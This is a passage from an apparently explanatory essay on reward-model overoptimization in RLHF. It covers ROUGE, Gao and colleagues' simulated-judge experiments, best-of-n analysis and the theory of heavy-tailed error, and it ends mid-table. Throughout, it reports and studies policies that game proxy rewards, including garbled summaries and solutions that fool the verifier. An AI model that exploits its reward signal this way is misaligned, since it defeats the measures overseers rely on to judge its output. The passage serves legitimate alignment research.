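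Normally distributed noise in ROUGE would not explain why quality peaked as summaries were selected for higher ROUGE scores. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. If ROUGE and quality had followed a correlated normal distribution, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.22. The best of ten summaries by ROUGE would then be about 0.34 standard deviations better than average, and the best of 2,048 about 0.75, so quality would keep rising slowly. The peak means that either the relation between ROUGE and quality changed at high scores or the errors were not normally distributed.

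### Did ROUGE and the reward model fail for the same reason?

The ROUGE result shows that overoptimization can happen even when the proxy is not fitted to data, but ROUGE and the reward model have different weaknesses, so it does not show that the reward model would have failed without its fitting errors. For example, counting single words cannot distinguish a boss who fires an employee from an employee who fires a boss, while the reward models almost always detected reversals of this kind.

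ROUGE and the reward model also differ at the top of their scales. An exact copy of the reference summary always gets the maximum ROUGE score. Labelers comparing this copy with the reference would have to choose at random, so they would prefer it 50% of the time, compared with 43% for even the large supervised model. Under a version of ROUGE that gives the maximum score only to an exact copy, quality would therefore recover with unlimited optimization. It would decline before that point, among summaries that share many words with the reference but aren't as good. The reward model has no such safe maximum, and as far as anyone optimized it, higher scores led to stranger text.

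Evidence from policies trained with human feedback suggests that ROUGE can fail even when nobody optimizes it. On pairs of summaries from these policies, its agreement with labelers fell from about 57% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. The policies had trained against a reward model, so their training did not reward high ROUGE scores. A likely reason for the drop is that their summaries were often better than the references, and once most summaries surpass a reference, resembling it is no longer a sign of quality. The supervised model's log probability, which measures how likely that model considers a text, also fell to 50% agreement or below on these pairs, and a larger supervised model did not reliably do better. Defenders of distribution shift can cite these results as evidence that even a fixed formula can fail outside the range where people had checked it.

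The amount of optimization differed too. By the usual calculation, best-of-2,048 moves at most 6.6 nats from the starting policy, about a fortieth of the distance to the policy that wrote the gymnastics summary. Results from optimizing ROUGE therefore peaked among texts that the supervised model could plausibly have written. A closer control would have used a formula that agreed with labelers as often as the reward model did at the start, and trained PPO policies against both with the same range of penalties. If results for both had then declined at similar distances from the starting policy, fitting errors would have looked unimportant.

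All three networks fitted to human labels withstood more optimization than ROUGE, a formula that is not fitted to data, and produced better summaries at their peak. If fitting a proxy to a limited set of labels were the main source of overoptimization, ROUGE should have held up better than the networks.

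## The 2022 experiments with a simulated judge

In the Reddit experiments, people had to judge every summary used to calculate the true score, which limited how many policies and reward models Stiennon and colleagues could compare. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with another reward model. This made the true score easy to measure and let them change one part of the experiment while keeping the rest fixed.

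### How the simulation worked

The judge was a gold reward model with 6 billion (6B) parameters. It came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that taught the language model GPT-3 to follow instructions. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on human-written answers to get a starting policy, usually with 1.2B parameters.
2. The policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher. This gave 100,000 labeled comparisons.
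3. Proxy reward models with 3 million (3M) to 3B parameters learned from these labels.
4. The researchers optimized the policy against one frozen proxy, using either PPO or best-of-*n*, and scored the results with the gold model.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, explains that the judge is made much larger than the proxies in order to imitate a real project, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

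The labels always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, even when the two scores were nearly equal, so they contained no random mistakes. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore about one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

Best-of-*n* has a further advantage, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from April 2022, explains. Researchers can draw *N* answers once, rank them by proxy score, and calculate the result for every smaller *n*. The answer ranked *i*-th from the bottom wins a random group of *n* with probability

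$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

With four answers and *n* = 2, the worst answer never wins, and the others win with probabilities of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Averaging the true scores with these probabilities as weights uses every answer and gives a less noisy estimate than drawing new pairs.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the true score *R* against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, they found that the curves fit

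$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how quickly the improvement turns into a decline.

The true score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the score peaks at *d* = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the score peaks.) The score returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a value of β times that distance. It returns to zero when *d* is e times larger.

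Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-*n*. These values are invented, but the pattern is the one in the formula:

| Answers drawn (*n*) | KL divergence (nats) | Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Halving β would move the peak from 4 to 16 nats and double its height. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score reaches a peak of 1.36 at 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats.

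These formulas fit and extrapolated better than the others Gao and colleagues tried. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so they expected it to fail near the starting point. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although its curve looked nearly straight.

### The prediction at 60,000 samples

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then drew up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new true scores well. According to OpenAI's earlier post, the true score began to fall at roughly 10 nats under reinforcement learning in tasks such as summarization.

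This was an advance prediction, and it is good evidence that the decline follows a regular curve. It extrapolated less far than the sixtyfold increase in samples suggests, because *d* grew by only 30%. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker. Gao and colleagues wrote in the version published in 2023 that they chose that formula after seeing all the data and then checked whether coefficients fitted to the early part of each curve predicted the rest.

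A regular decline under two optimization methods makes an isolated bug very unlikely, but distribution shift remains possible.

### More passes, more data and larger reward models

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Gao and colleagues compared three training schedules to find out whether these models needed more data or only more training steps.

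| Training schedule | Loss on held-out comparisons | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 1.3% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 5.5% |

Training the reward model for four passes over the same comparisons gave the same true score after optimization as training it for one pass. Training it on four times as many comparisons, for the same number of steps as the four passes, gave a substantially better score. If memorized labels had caused the exploitation, the extra passes should have made it worse.

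The test provides little evidence about reward models that people would actually use, though. Models trained on 2,000 comparisons had learned almost nothing that a policy could exploit. The extra passes also slightly reduced the held-out loss, so there was no sign of harmful memorization. A stronger test would have trained on all 90,000 comparisons repeatedly until the held-out loss began to rise, then checked whether the true score peaked earlier.

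Gao and colleagues also predicted that two reward models with equal held-out loss would be equally robust, regardless of their size and training data. Their results support this weakly. They measured robustness by the true score at *n* = 1,000, which mixes the early gain with the later decline, so a reward model could do well by this measure because it had a higher α. Even a weak relation suggests that ordinary prediction errors matter, but it isn't evidence of memorization in particular, since a reward model can also have a high held-out loss because it is too small.

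The clearest trend came from varying the size of the proxy while keeping the data fixed. As size increased, β fell smoothly under both methods, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Under reinforcement learning, the same α worked for every size, so the differences came from β alone. Larger proxies were harder to exploit across a thousandfold increase in size. If memorization had been the main problem, they should have become easier to exploit over at least part of that range.

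The trend leaves open whether some decline would remain however large the proxy. Both formulas eventually give a decline for any positive β, but if β kept falling by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in proxy size, it would reach zero at a finite size. The experiment couldn't follow the trend that far because the proxies had to stay smaller than the 6B judge.

### Larger policies and the KL penalty

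Yudkowsky's prediction that stronger optimizers do more damage did not hold for the two policies Gao and colleagues compared. The 6B policy started with better answers than the 1.2B policy and gained less from optimization. But both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and true scores were almost identical. Results were similar whether the reward model had 12M or 3B parameters.

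Distribution shift predicts this result if equal KL divergence means an equal distance from familiar answers. The result is evidence against the idea that larger policies are better at finding the reward model's weak spots, but only at the sizes tested. A larger policy also isn't necessarily a stronger optimizer. In best-of-*n*, the number of draws determines the strength of the search, whichever policy generates the answers. Gao and colleagues suggested that a larger policy might only model human-written answers better, without applying more optimization to the reward model.

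With the KL penalty, the true score again depended only on how far the policy had moved. A penalized policy stopped earlier on the same curve, so stopping an unpenalized run at the right moment would have worked just as well. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

At the same divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without it, but no higher true scores. A commenter on a forum post by leogao, the paper's first author, found this shocking because it means the two procedures produce different policies that the gold model happens to rate equally. One of the researchers guessed that penalized runs take many more steps to reach the same divergence, and that "those extra steps do something weird". Whatever the cause, the penalty did not make the policy exploit the reward model less at a given divergence.

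Distance is harder to defend as the cause when the two optimization methods are compared. Reinforcement learning had to move the policy much further than best-of-*n* did to reach its peak true score. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a policy can drift in directions that affect neither score, while a small change in the right direction can alter its behaviour substantially. When they plotted true score against proxy score instead of against distance, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The proxy score therefore predicts the decline better than distance does.

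### The argument from the falling score

Gao and colleagues also used the decline as evidence about its mechanism. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the average true score rises in a straight line as the proxy score rises.
2. If such noise were the only problem, stronger optimization would never lower the true score.
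3. The true score did fall while the proxy score kept rising.
4. Either the noise breaks these assumptions, or other kinds of Goodhart effect are at work.
5. Extremal Goodhart is probably the main cause of the decline and of the β term, while the α term reflects regressional Goodhart.

They proved the first premise for normal noise, and approximately for noise confined to a very narrow range. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extended it to all independent noise with a log-concave distribution, which has a single peak and no heavy tails. With such noise, the average true score never falls as the proxy score rises, however the true scores are distributed. The measured decline therefore rules out a wide class of harmless errors as the explanation.

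Many other kinds of noise remain possible. Heavy-tailed noise can undo the benefit of selection, and so can normal noise that is larger for bad answers than for good ones. It is also hard to believe that the noise is independent of answer quality when it is a neural network's reaction to particular words. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) also require independence for their guarantees about light-tailed errors, but they say this assumption seems not to hold in practice.

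In the fourth step, failures on unfamiliar inputs count as another kind of Goodhart effect. The falling score therefore shows that independent, well-behaved noise was not the whole problem, but not that Goodhart theory explains the rest better than ordinary machine learning does.

Gao and colleagues' judgement that the rest is mainly extremal is an interpretation, reached partly by setting aside the alternatives. They expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart in their data, and they thought the policies were too weak for adversarial Goodhart. The decline under best-of-*n* is a better reason to doubt a purely causal explanation, because best-of-*n* selects answers without intervening to change them.

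No experiment in the paper varied distance from the training distribution separately from the proxy score. As optimization continued, answers became less typical of the starting policy and scored higher with the proxy, so either change could have caused the decline. An experiment could have separated the two by moving a policy equally far without raising its proxy score, then checking how accurately the reward model ranked its answers. If accuracy fell just as much, unfamiliarity would be enough to explain the errors, whereas if it stayed high, the search for high scores would be responsible.

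The formula also fits poorly with the idea that β measures failures outside the training distribution, because the β term lowers the true score as soon as optimization begins. In the worked example, it has already cancelled 30% of the linear gain at *n* = 10, yet the best of ten answers from the starting policy is hardly unfamiliar text.

In the same forum discussion, a commenter raised this concern more generally, doubting that Goodhart effects "should be so neatly seperable" into terms of a formula. One of the researchers replied that regressional Goodhart can be cleanly separated where the noise satisfies the assumptions of their proof, but agreed that "the rest is a bit blurry". The 2023 version of the paper keeps the argument up to its fourth step but omits the discussion of the other three mechanisms, including the judgement that the decline was mainly extremal.

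Later work supplies some of the missing evidence for reinforcement learning. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the original labels and changed only how much each one counted. A comparison receives the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(A)\,\pi(B)}{\pi_0(A)\,\pi_0(B)}$$

where A and B are the two answers, π is the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. If optimization has doubled the probability of both answers, their comparison counts four times as much. Periodically refitting the reward model in this way produced better policies than standard PPO on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

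Less memorization is unlikely to explain the improvement, because no new labels entered the training and uneven weights usually make an estimate noisier. The natural explanation is a better match between the labels and the policy's current answers. Ackermann and colleagues derive it from a standard problem in statistics, in which a model too limited to be right everywhere has to be most accurate where it will be used. Such a model can fail even with unlimited labels from the starting policy. This supports distribution shift but doesn't distinguish it from extremal Goodhart as Gao and colleagues defined that term.

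### Best-of-*n* and the unchanged policy

Distribution shift does not easily explain the best-of-*n* results. The true score fell even though every candidate answer came from the unchanged policy. The proxies had learned from pairs of that policy's own answers, so the candidates should have resembled their training data.

Gui and colleagues give a formula that shows what must have gone wrong. Rank a policy's answers to a prompt by proxy score, from *u* = 0 for the lowest to *u* = 1 for the highest, and write *Q*(*u*) for the average true score at rank *u*. The expected true score of best-of-*n* is

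$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor *n**u*^(*n*−1) gives the top ranks more weight as *n* increases. With *n* = 64, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of answers. Gui and colleagues proved that if *Q* never falls as rank increases, *V* never falls as *n* increases. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured therefore means that some of the proxy's highest-ranked answers were worse on average than answers it ranked slightly lower. This was already true of the starting policy's answers before any selection.

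The invented reward model that overrated a nonsense phrase failed in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) has a similar example with only five possible outputs. The rarest output has the highest proxy score but a true reward of 0.10. As *n* increases, best-of-*n* raises the average true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10.

The candidates have the same distribution as the training answers, but the winners do not. At *n* = 60,000, the KL divergence between the winners and the training answers is 10 nats. The usual statistical definition of distribution shift requires only a change in how often each input occurs, so the winners count as a shifted distribution.

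The reward model was trained on the right distribution, but its training data included very few answers near the top. The 90,000 training comparisons contained 180,000 answers, of which we would expect about 180 to be in the top thousandth for their prompt. We would expect only about three to be in the top 60,000th, where most of the winners come from at *n* = 60,000.

Best-of-*n* can make any particular answer at most *n* times more likely than it was under the starting policy. This is the factor *k* from the Atari experiments, and here it is always finite. If a reward model's average squared error is 0.01 on the starting policy's answers, its average on the selected answers can be at most 0.1 at *n* = 10, but up to 10 at *n* = 1,000. Accuracy on the starting policy therefore keeps the error on selected answers low when *n* is small, but guarantees almost nothing when *n* is large.

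Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this loss of protection can matter. They measured the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's own answers and showed that best-of-*n* can still get worse once *n* passes a critical value. They also proved a limit for every method that relies on an imperfect reward model. In the worst case, the method falls short of a better policy by at least

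$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C \cdot \varepsilon^2}$$

where ε² is the average squared error and *C* measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the starting policy. If the better policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives 1% of the time, *C* is 100. With ε² = 0.01, the guaranteed loss is then 0.25. Small average errors can thus be costly whenever good answers are rare, even if the selection method is cleverer than best-of-*n*.

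The other description is that best-of-*n* selects errors. On this account, answers win because the reward model has overrated them, and unfamiliarity isn't the reason it misjudges them. We could separate the two accounts by testing the reward model on equally rare answers chosen in another way, such as those the gold model scores highest. If the reward model misjudges those too, unfamiliarity is a good explanation, but if it scores them accurately, selection of errors is a better one. Gao and colleagues did not report this comparison.

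Even then, selecting errors lowers the true score only if the errors among the top-ranked answers outweigh the real gain.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reported a similar decline, with correct answers as the true score. The researchers trained a 6B model to judge solutions and used it to choose among many candidates. Performance improved up to 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, which they attributed to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Gao and colleagues would call much the same curve extremal Goodhart, and we can't tell from the curves alone which name is better.

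Such declines don't always occur at the values of *n* people commonly use. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, using 32 answers per prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. But 32 answers are too few to show a decline that starts at a larger *n*, as in the worked example above, where the true score peaks at *n* = 148.

One of their tests shows that a reward model's input can be unfamiliar even when the answers are familiar. The researchers kept a fixed set of 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and changed only the reward model's input. When a reward model called Tulu was given both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline. When it was given the answer alone, accuracy peaked at *n* = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points at *n* = 256. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers kept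 the normal format and masked the question, so the odd format seems to have mattered more than the missing information. An ordinary distribution shift in the reward model's input had made its highest scores unreliable.

### A judge of the same kind

The gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues published the answers that best-of-*n* selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

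| Answers drawn (*n*) | Selected answer | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The sponge is the correct answer, but the gold model gave the pothole a higher score. The true score, as the gold model measures it, was therefore highest at the end, although most people would say that the answers got worse after *n* = 10. Scores for a single question are also much noisier than averages over many prompts, which form the smooth curves.

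The judge's scores define the goal, so the simulation also excludes labeling failures like the robot hand and possibly the copied summaries. In their post, leogao acknowledges that most of the difficulty of choosing a good training objective may lie in the gap between labels and intentions.

The judge and the proxies also had the same GPT-3 architecture and came from the same family of pretrained models. A proxy may therefore be better at imitating this judge than a person, and may share mistakes with the judge that the experiment can't detect. In the 2023 version, Gao and colleagues added that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates the problem more as the proxy approaches the judge's size. Part of the fall in β with proxy size could come from larger proxies being more similar to the judge.

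The 2022 experiments used one set of prompts and mostly default training settings, though results were visually similar in WebGPT, a project on answering questions with a web browser. The pattern has also appeared with a different type of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions against written grading criteria. On a separate set of harder questions, its true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

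The choice of judge also limits what the experiment can show about Goodhart's law. The goal was the output of a neural network, so a proxy of the same size could in principle have copied it exactly, given enough comparisons. The proxies differed from the goal only because they were smaller and had seen limited data, and under the ordinary explanation, those faults cause overoptimization. Evidence that overoptimization would persist without those faults has to come from a proxy that differs from its goal for some other reason, as ROUGE does.

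## Can random error alone make quality fall?

In the simplest statistical account of overoptimization, a reward model's score is true quality plus random error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a large error. If this alone could make quality fall, we would learn little about reward models in particular from the decline, because any noisy measurement could produce it. The answer depends on how common very large errors are, and on whether good and bad outputs are equally likely to have them.

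### Normal error slows the gain

Write *U* = *V* + *X* again, where *U* is the proxy score, *V* the true quality and *X* the error. Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero, and their variances are 1 and 0.25. The variance of *V* is then 1/1.25 of the total, so each extra point of proxy score brings 0.8 points of quality. Best-of-*n* gives these averages:

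| Outputs drawn (*n*) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 |

The proxy becomes a worse measure of quality at high scores. Its correlation with quality is 0.89 across all outputs but 0.53 within the top 1%, where scores are close together and error accounts for more of the differences between them. Selecting for a higher score still improves quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case.

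They also dropped the assumption that error and quality are independent. If *V* has variance *a*, *X* has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the gain in quality per point of proxy score is

$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}$$

With *c* = 0, the gain is again 0.8. If the reward model tends to overrate good outputs, with *c* = 0.4, the gain drops to 0.68. If it tends to underrate them, with *c* = −0.4, the gain rises to 1.33, because an output that scores well despite being underrated must be very good.

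The gain can be negative only if the error varies more than quality does and tends to fall steeply as quality rises. With *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers average quality by a quarter of a point. But quality then falls from the first step, because average quality is a straight-line function of the score when *V* and *X* are jointly normal. A true score that rises and then falls therefore rules out jointly normal error, whether or not the error depends on quality.

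### What heavy tails change

In a normal distribution, values quickly become rarer as they get further from the average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that grew into the paper by Kwa and colleagues, points out that fewer than 1% of draws at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the value rises. For example, suppose an error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for *x* of at least 1. Then 51% of errors above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of errors above 100 are also above 101.

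An output can get a very high score from good quality plus a fairly large error, or from ordinary quality plus an enormous error. The first is more likely when quality and error are both normally distributed. But if the error has a much heavier tail than quality, the second is more likely, so a very high score is almost no evidence of good quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed several distributions of independent error. In two of their cases, quality is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential distribution, which lies on the border between light and heavy tails, average quality rises as selection gets stronger, then levels off. They call this weak Goodhart because further optimization is useless but harmless. If the error follows a power law, like 1/*x*³, average quality rises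 and then falls, which they call strong Goodhart.

Here is an example of the second kind. The error is never below 0.1, and it exceeds any larger value *x* with probability (0.1/*x*)³. The proxy looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.96 with quality. Someone keeps every output that scores above a threshold:

| Threshold | Share of outputs above it | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All | 0.50 |
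| 0.6 | 55% | 0.72 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 in 89,000 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

Average quality peaks when about 8% of outputs pass the threshold. For any threshold *m* of 1.1 or higher, average quality equals *m*/(2*m* − 1), which falls toward 0.5, the average for unselected outputs, as the threshold rises.

So random error alone can make quality fall, with no overfitting, distribution shift or adversary. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selection for power-law errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share than √(ρ⁻² − 1) may be counterproductive. That limit is 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. In the example above, the rule gives 30%, but quality keeps improving until the share falls to 8%. The rule is therefore better used as a warning that a high correlation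 offers little protection than as a guide to where quality will peak.

Kwa and colleagues proved a more general result. If independent error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, and quality's tail is lighter by more than a linear factor, the average quality of outputs scoring above a threshold returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

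They also showed that a KL penalty need not prevent the problem. Suppose the starting policy's proxy scores exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³, so outputs that score above a million have a probability of one in 10¹⁸. Now suppose a new policy raises that probability to one in 100,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by about 15, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003 nats. Its average quality hardly changes unless the rare outputs are extremely good or bad. If the scores were normally distributed with variance 1, a policy with the same KL divergence could raise its average score by at most 0.024.

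The KL divergence is so small because it weights the logarithm of the increase by the output's new probability, which is still tiny. The chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in probability and divides by the old value, would be about 100 million here. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training would find such a policy. They think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and they note that a bounded reward removes the danger.

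### Independent error has a floor

Independent error can cancel the benefit of optimization, but it cannot push average quality below its starting level. If an output must score at least 5 to pass, one with quality 1 needs an error of at least 4, and one with quality 0 needs an error of at least 5. If both errors come from the same distribution, the better output is at least as likely to pass. The same is true of every pair of outputs, so selection never favours the worse one.

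The argument applies to best-of-*n* as well as to a threshold. It also applies to the ideal policy under a KL penalty, because that policy changes an output's probability based only on its score and favours higher scores. So if optimizing a proxy in one of these ways lowers average quality below the starting policy's, the error must depend on quality.

In the discussion under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where you began isn't very bad. The commenter added that an AI company could read the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm. One of the post's writers replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses a skill completely, and that a model no better aligned than before its alignment training would be a bad outcome for the company.

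Another commenter rejected the independence assumption, arguing that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in familiar situations may be unrelated or even opposed to the goal elsewhere. For example, smiles are a good sign of happiness among people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. The post's writers agreed that independence was a strong assumption. They had chosen it to study regressional Goodhart, and one of them thought extremal Goodhart was more important overall.

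### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They tested two open models, one with 1.4B parameters and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

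Random sampling rarely finds outputs with extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for them with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored 2.24, but the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original model and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Sampling outputs and keeping the best would raise it far more at the same KL divergence.

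They measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true quality. But if the error is independent of true quality, a heavy-tailed error would make the scores heavy-tailed too. The light-tailed scores of these models are therefore good evidence against heavy-tailed independent error, the only kind of independent error that can lower quality.

The evidence has two weaknesses. First, the tests could have missed rare outputs. The invented nonsense phrase from earlier appears in one output in 10,000, so a sample of 16,000 would contain it only once or twice, and the search did not cover every possible sequence. Second, the 2022 experiments used different reward models, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models could have had heavy-tailed errors even if these two did not. But they think a more likely explanation for the decline in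 quality is that error and quality depend on each other, since a policy that seeks out high error may produce features that people dislike.

### Error that depends on quality

When error depends on quality, selecting for higher scores can lower quality even if the tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with variance 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average quality have a normal error with variance 4, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

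Average quality then rises again and approaches 1, not zero as they say, because among the outputs with noisy scores, the better ones need a smaller error to score highly. The example still shows that the guarantee for light tails is fragile, since its reward model is more accurate than one that makes normal errors of variance 4 everywhere.

Neither of these averages is below the example's starting value of zero. Quality falls below that value only if large overestimates are more common among bad outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail gets heavier as quality gets worse. As selection becomes stronger, average quality falls without limit. In the simpler case of the nonsense phrase, the reward model overrated only the worst answers, and strong selection pushed the true score far below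 its starting value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed a similar case in which quality has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and low quality makes a large error more likely. In one version, outputs with a proxy score above 20 have an average quality of about 0.0025. Quality falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so a heavy tail doesn't explain why this case is so harmful. They conclude that when quality and error are both light-tailed, dependence between them doesn't change the kind of Goodhart effect, but they proved this only for jointly normal variables. The example with errors in the middle of the range shows that the conclusion doesn't hold for light tails in general.

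The harmful kind of dependence between error and quality can easily arise. The error is the score minus the quality, *X* = *U* − *V*. If scores stay within a narrow range but a few outputs are terrible, the largest errors must belong to those outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that when a measure has no long upper tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of a long upper tail in their reward models' scores on ordinary text.

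A language model's worst answers may be further from average than its best ones, but the evidence is limited. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70B reward model to score 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. For all four, the scores had a longer tail on the bad side than on the good side. Four prompts are very few, and the scores came from a reward model instead of human judges.

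In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi focus on causes rather than tails. They argue that a model can become misaligned if its learning ignores how goal and proxy are causally linked, for example through a hidden factor that influences both. This could be another source of dependence between error and quality.

### Checking the published results

The most heavily optimized summarizer of 2020 is the clearest candidate for a case where quality fell below its starting level. If the reward model's error had been independent of quality, even unlimited optimization would have left the summaries about as good as an ordinary draft from the supervised model. The published samples at 250 nats are garbled and contain an obscene demand. They are almost certainly worse than an ordinary draft, so error independent of quality does not explain them.

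The test assumes that only the score matters, but PPO may also change a policy in ways unrelated to the reward. The KL penalty makes this less likely because it penalizes drift even when the drift doesn't raise the reward. But the penalty was very weak in the runs that moved furthest, so the assumption may still be wrong for those runs.

Best-of-*n* would avoid this problem, but the 2022 experiments ran it only to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. In the formula for best-of-*n*, the true score returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak. A curve that follows the formula would therefore have fallen below its starting level during the experiments only if it peaked before 2.5 nats, or roughly best-of-32. If it peaked later, we cannot use this test to determine which kind of error caused the decline.

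The shape of the decline is also mild evidence against independent error. Under independent error, the true score cannot fall below its starting level, so the decline must eventually level off. Both of the 2022 formulas instead fall more and more steeply with distance and have no floor, and the best-of-*n* formula predicted the results between 6 and 10 nats well. But a heavy-tailed curve also steepens just after its peak, and 10 nats may be too early to see it flatten.

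If the reward model's error depended on quality in these experiments, independent noise, even if heavy-tailed, was not the whole cause of the fall in quality. Distribution shift, adversarial examples and extremal Goodhart could still explain why the reward model overrated bad outputs.

### How much gain can the labels support?

On a different statistical account, quality may fall only because a reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons is bound to be wrong about many outputs. Aouad and colleagues asked how much a policy can gain from *M* comparisons if it moves at most *K* nats from its starting point.

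In their model, there is a large pool of possible responses whose quality is independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction *p* of them admissible. The average gain in true quality can then never exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The term with *M* arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2*pM*. The quality of the best of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The table shows the limit for σ = 1 and an invented *p* of 1%:

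| Comparisons (*M*) | Largest possible average gain | KL divergence at which the labels become the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.47 | 3.0 nats |
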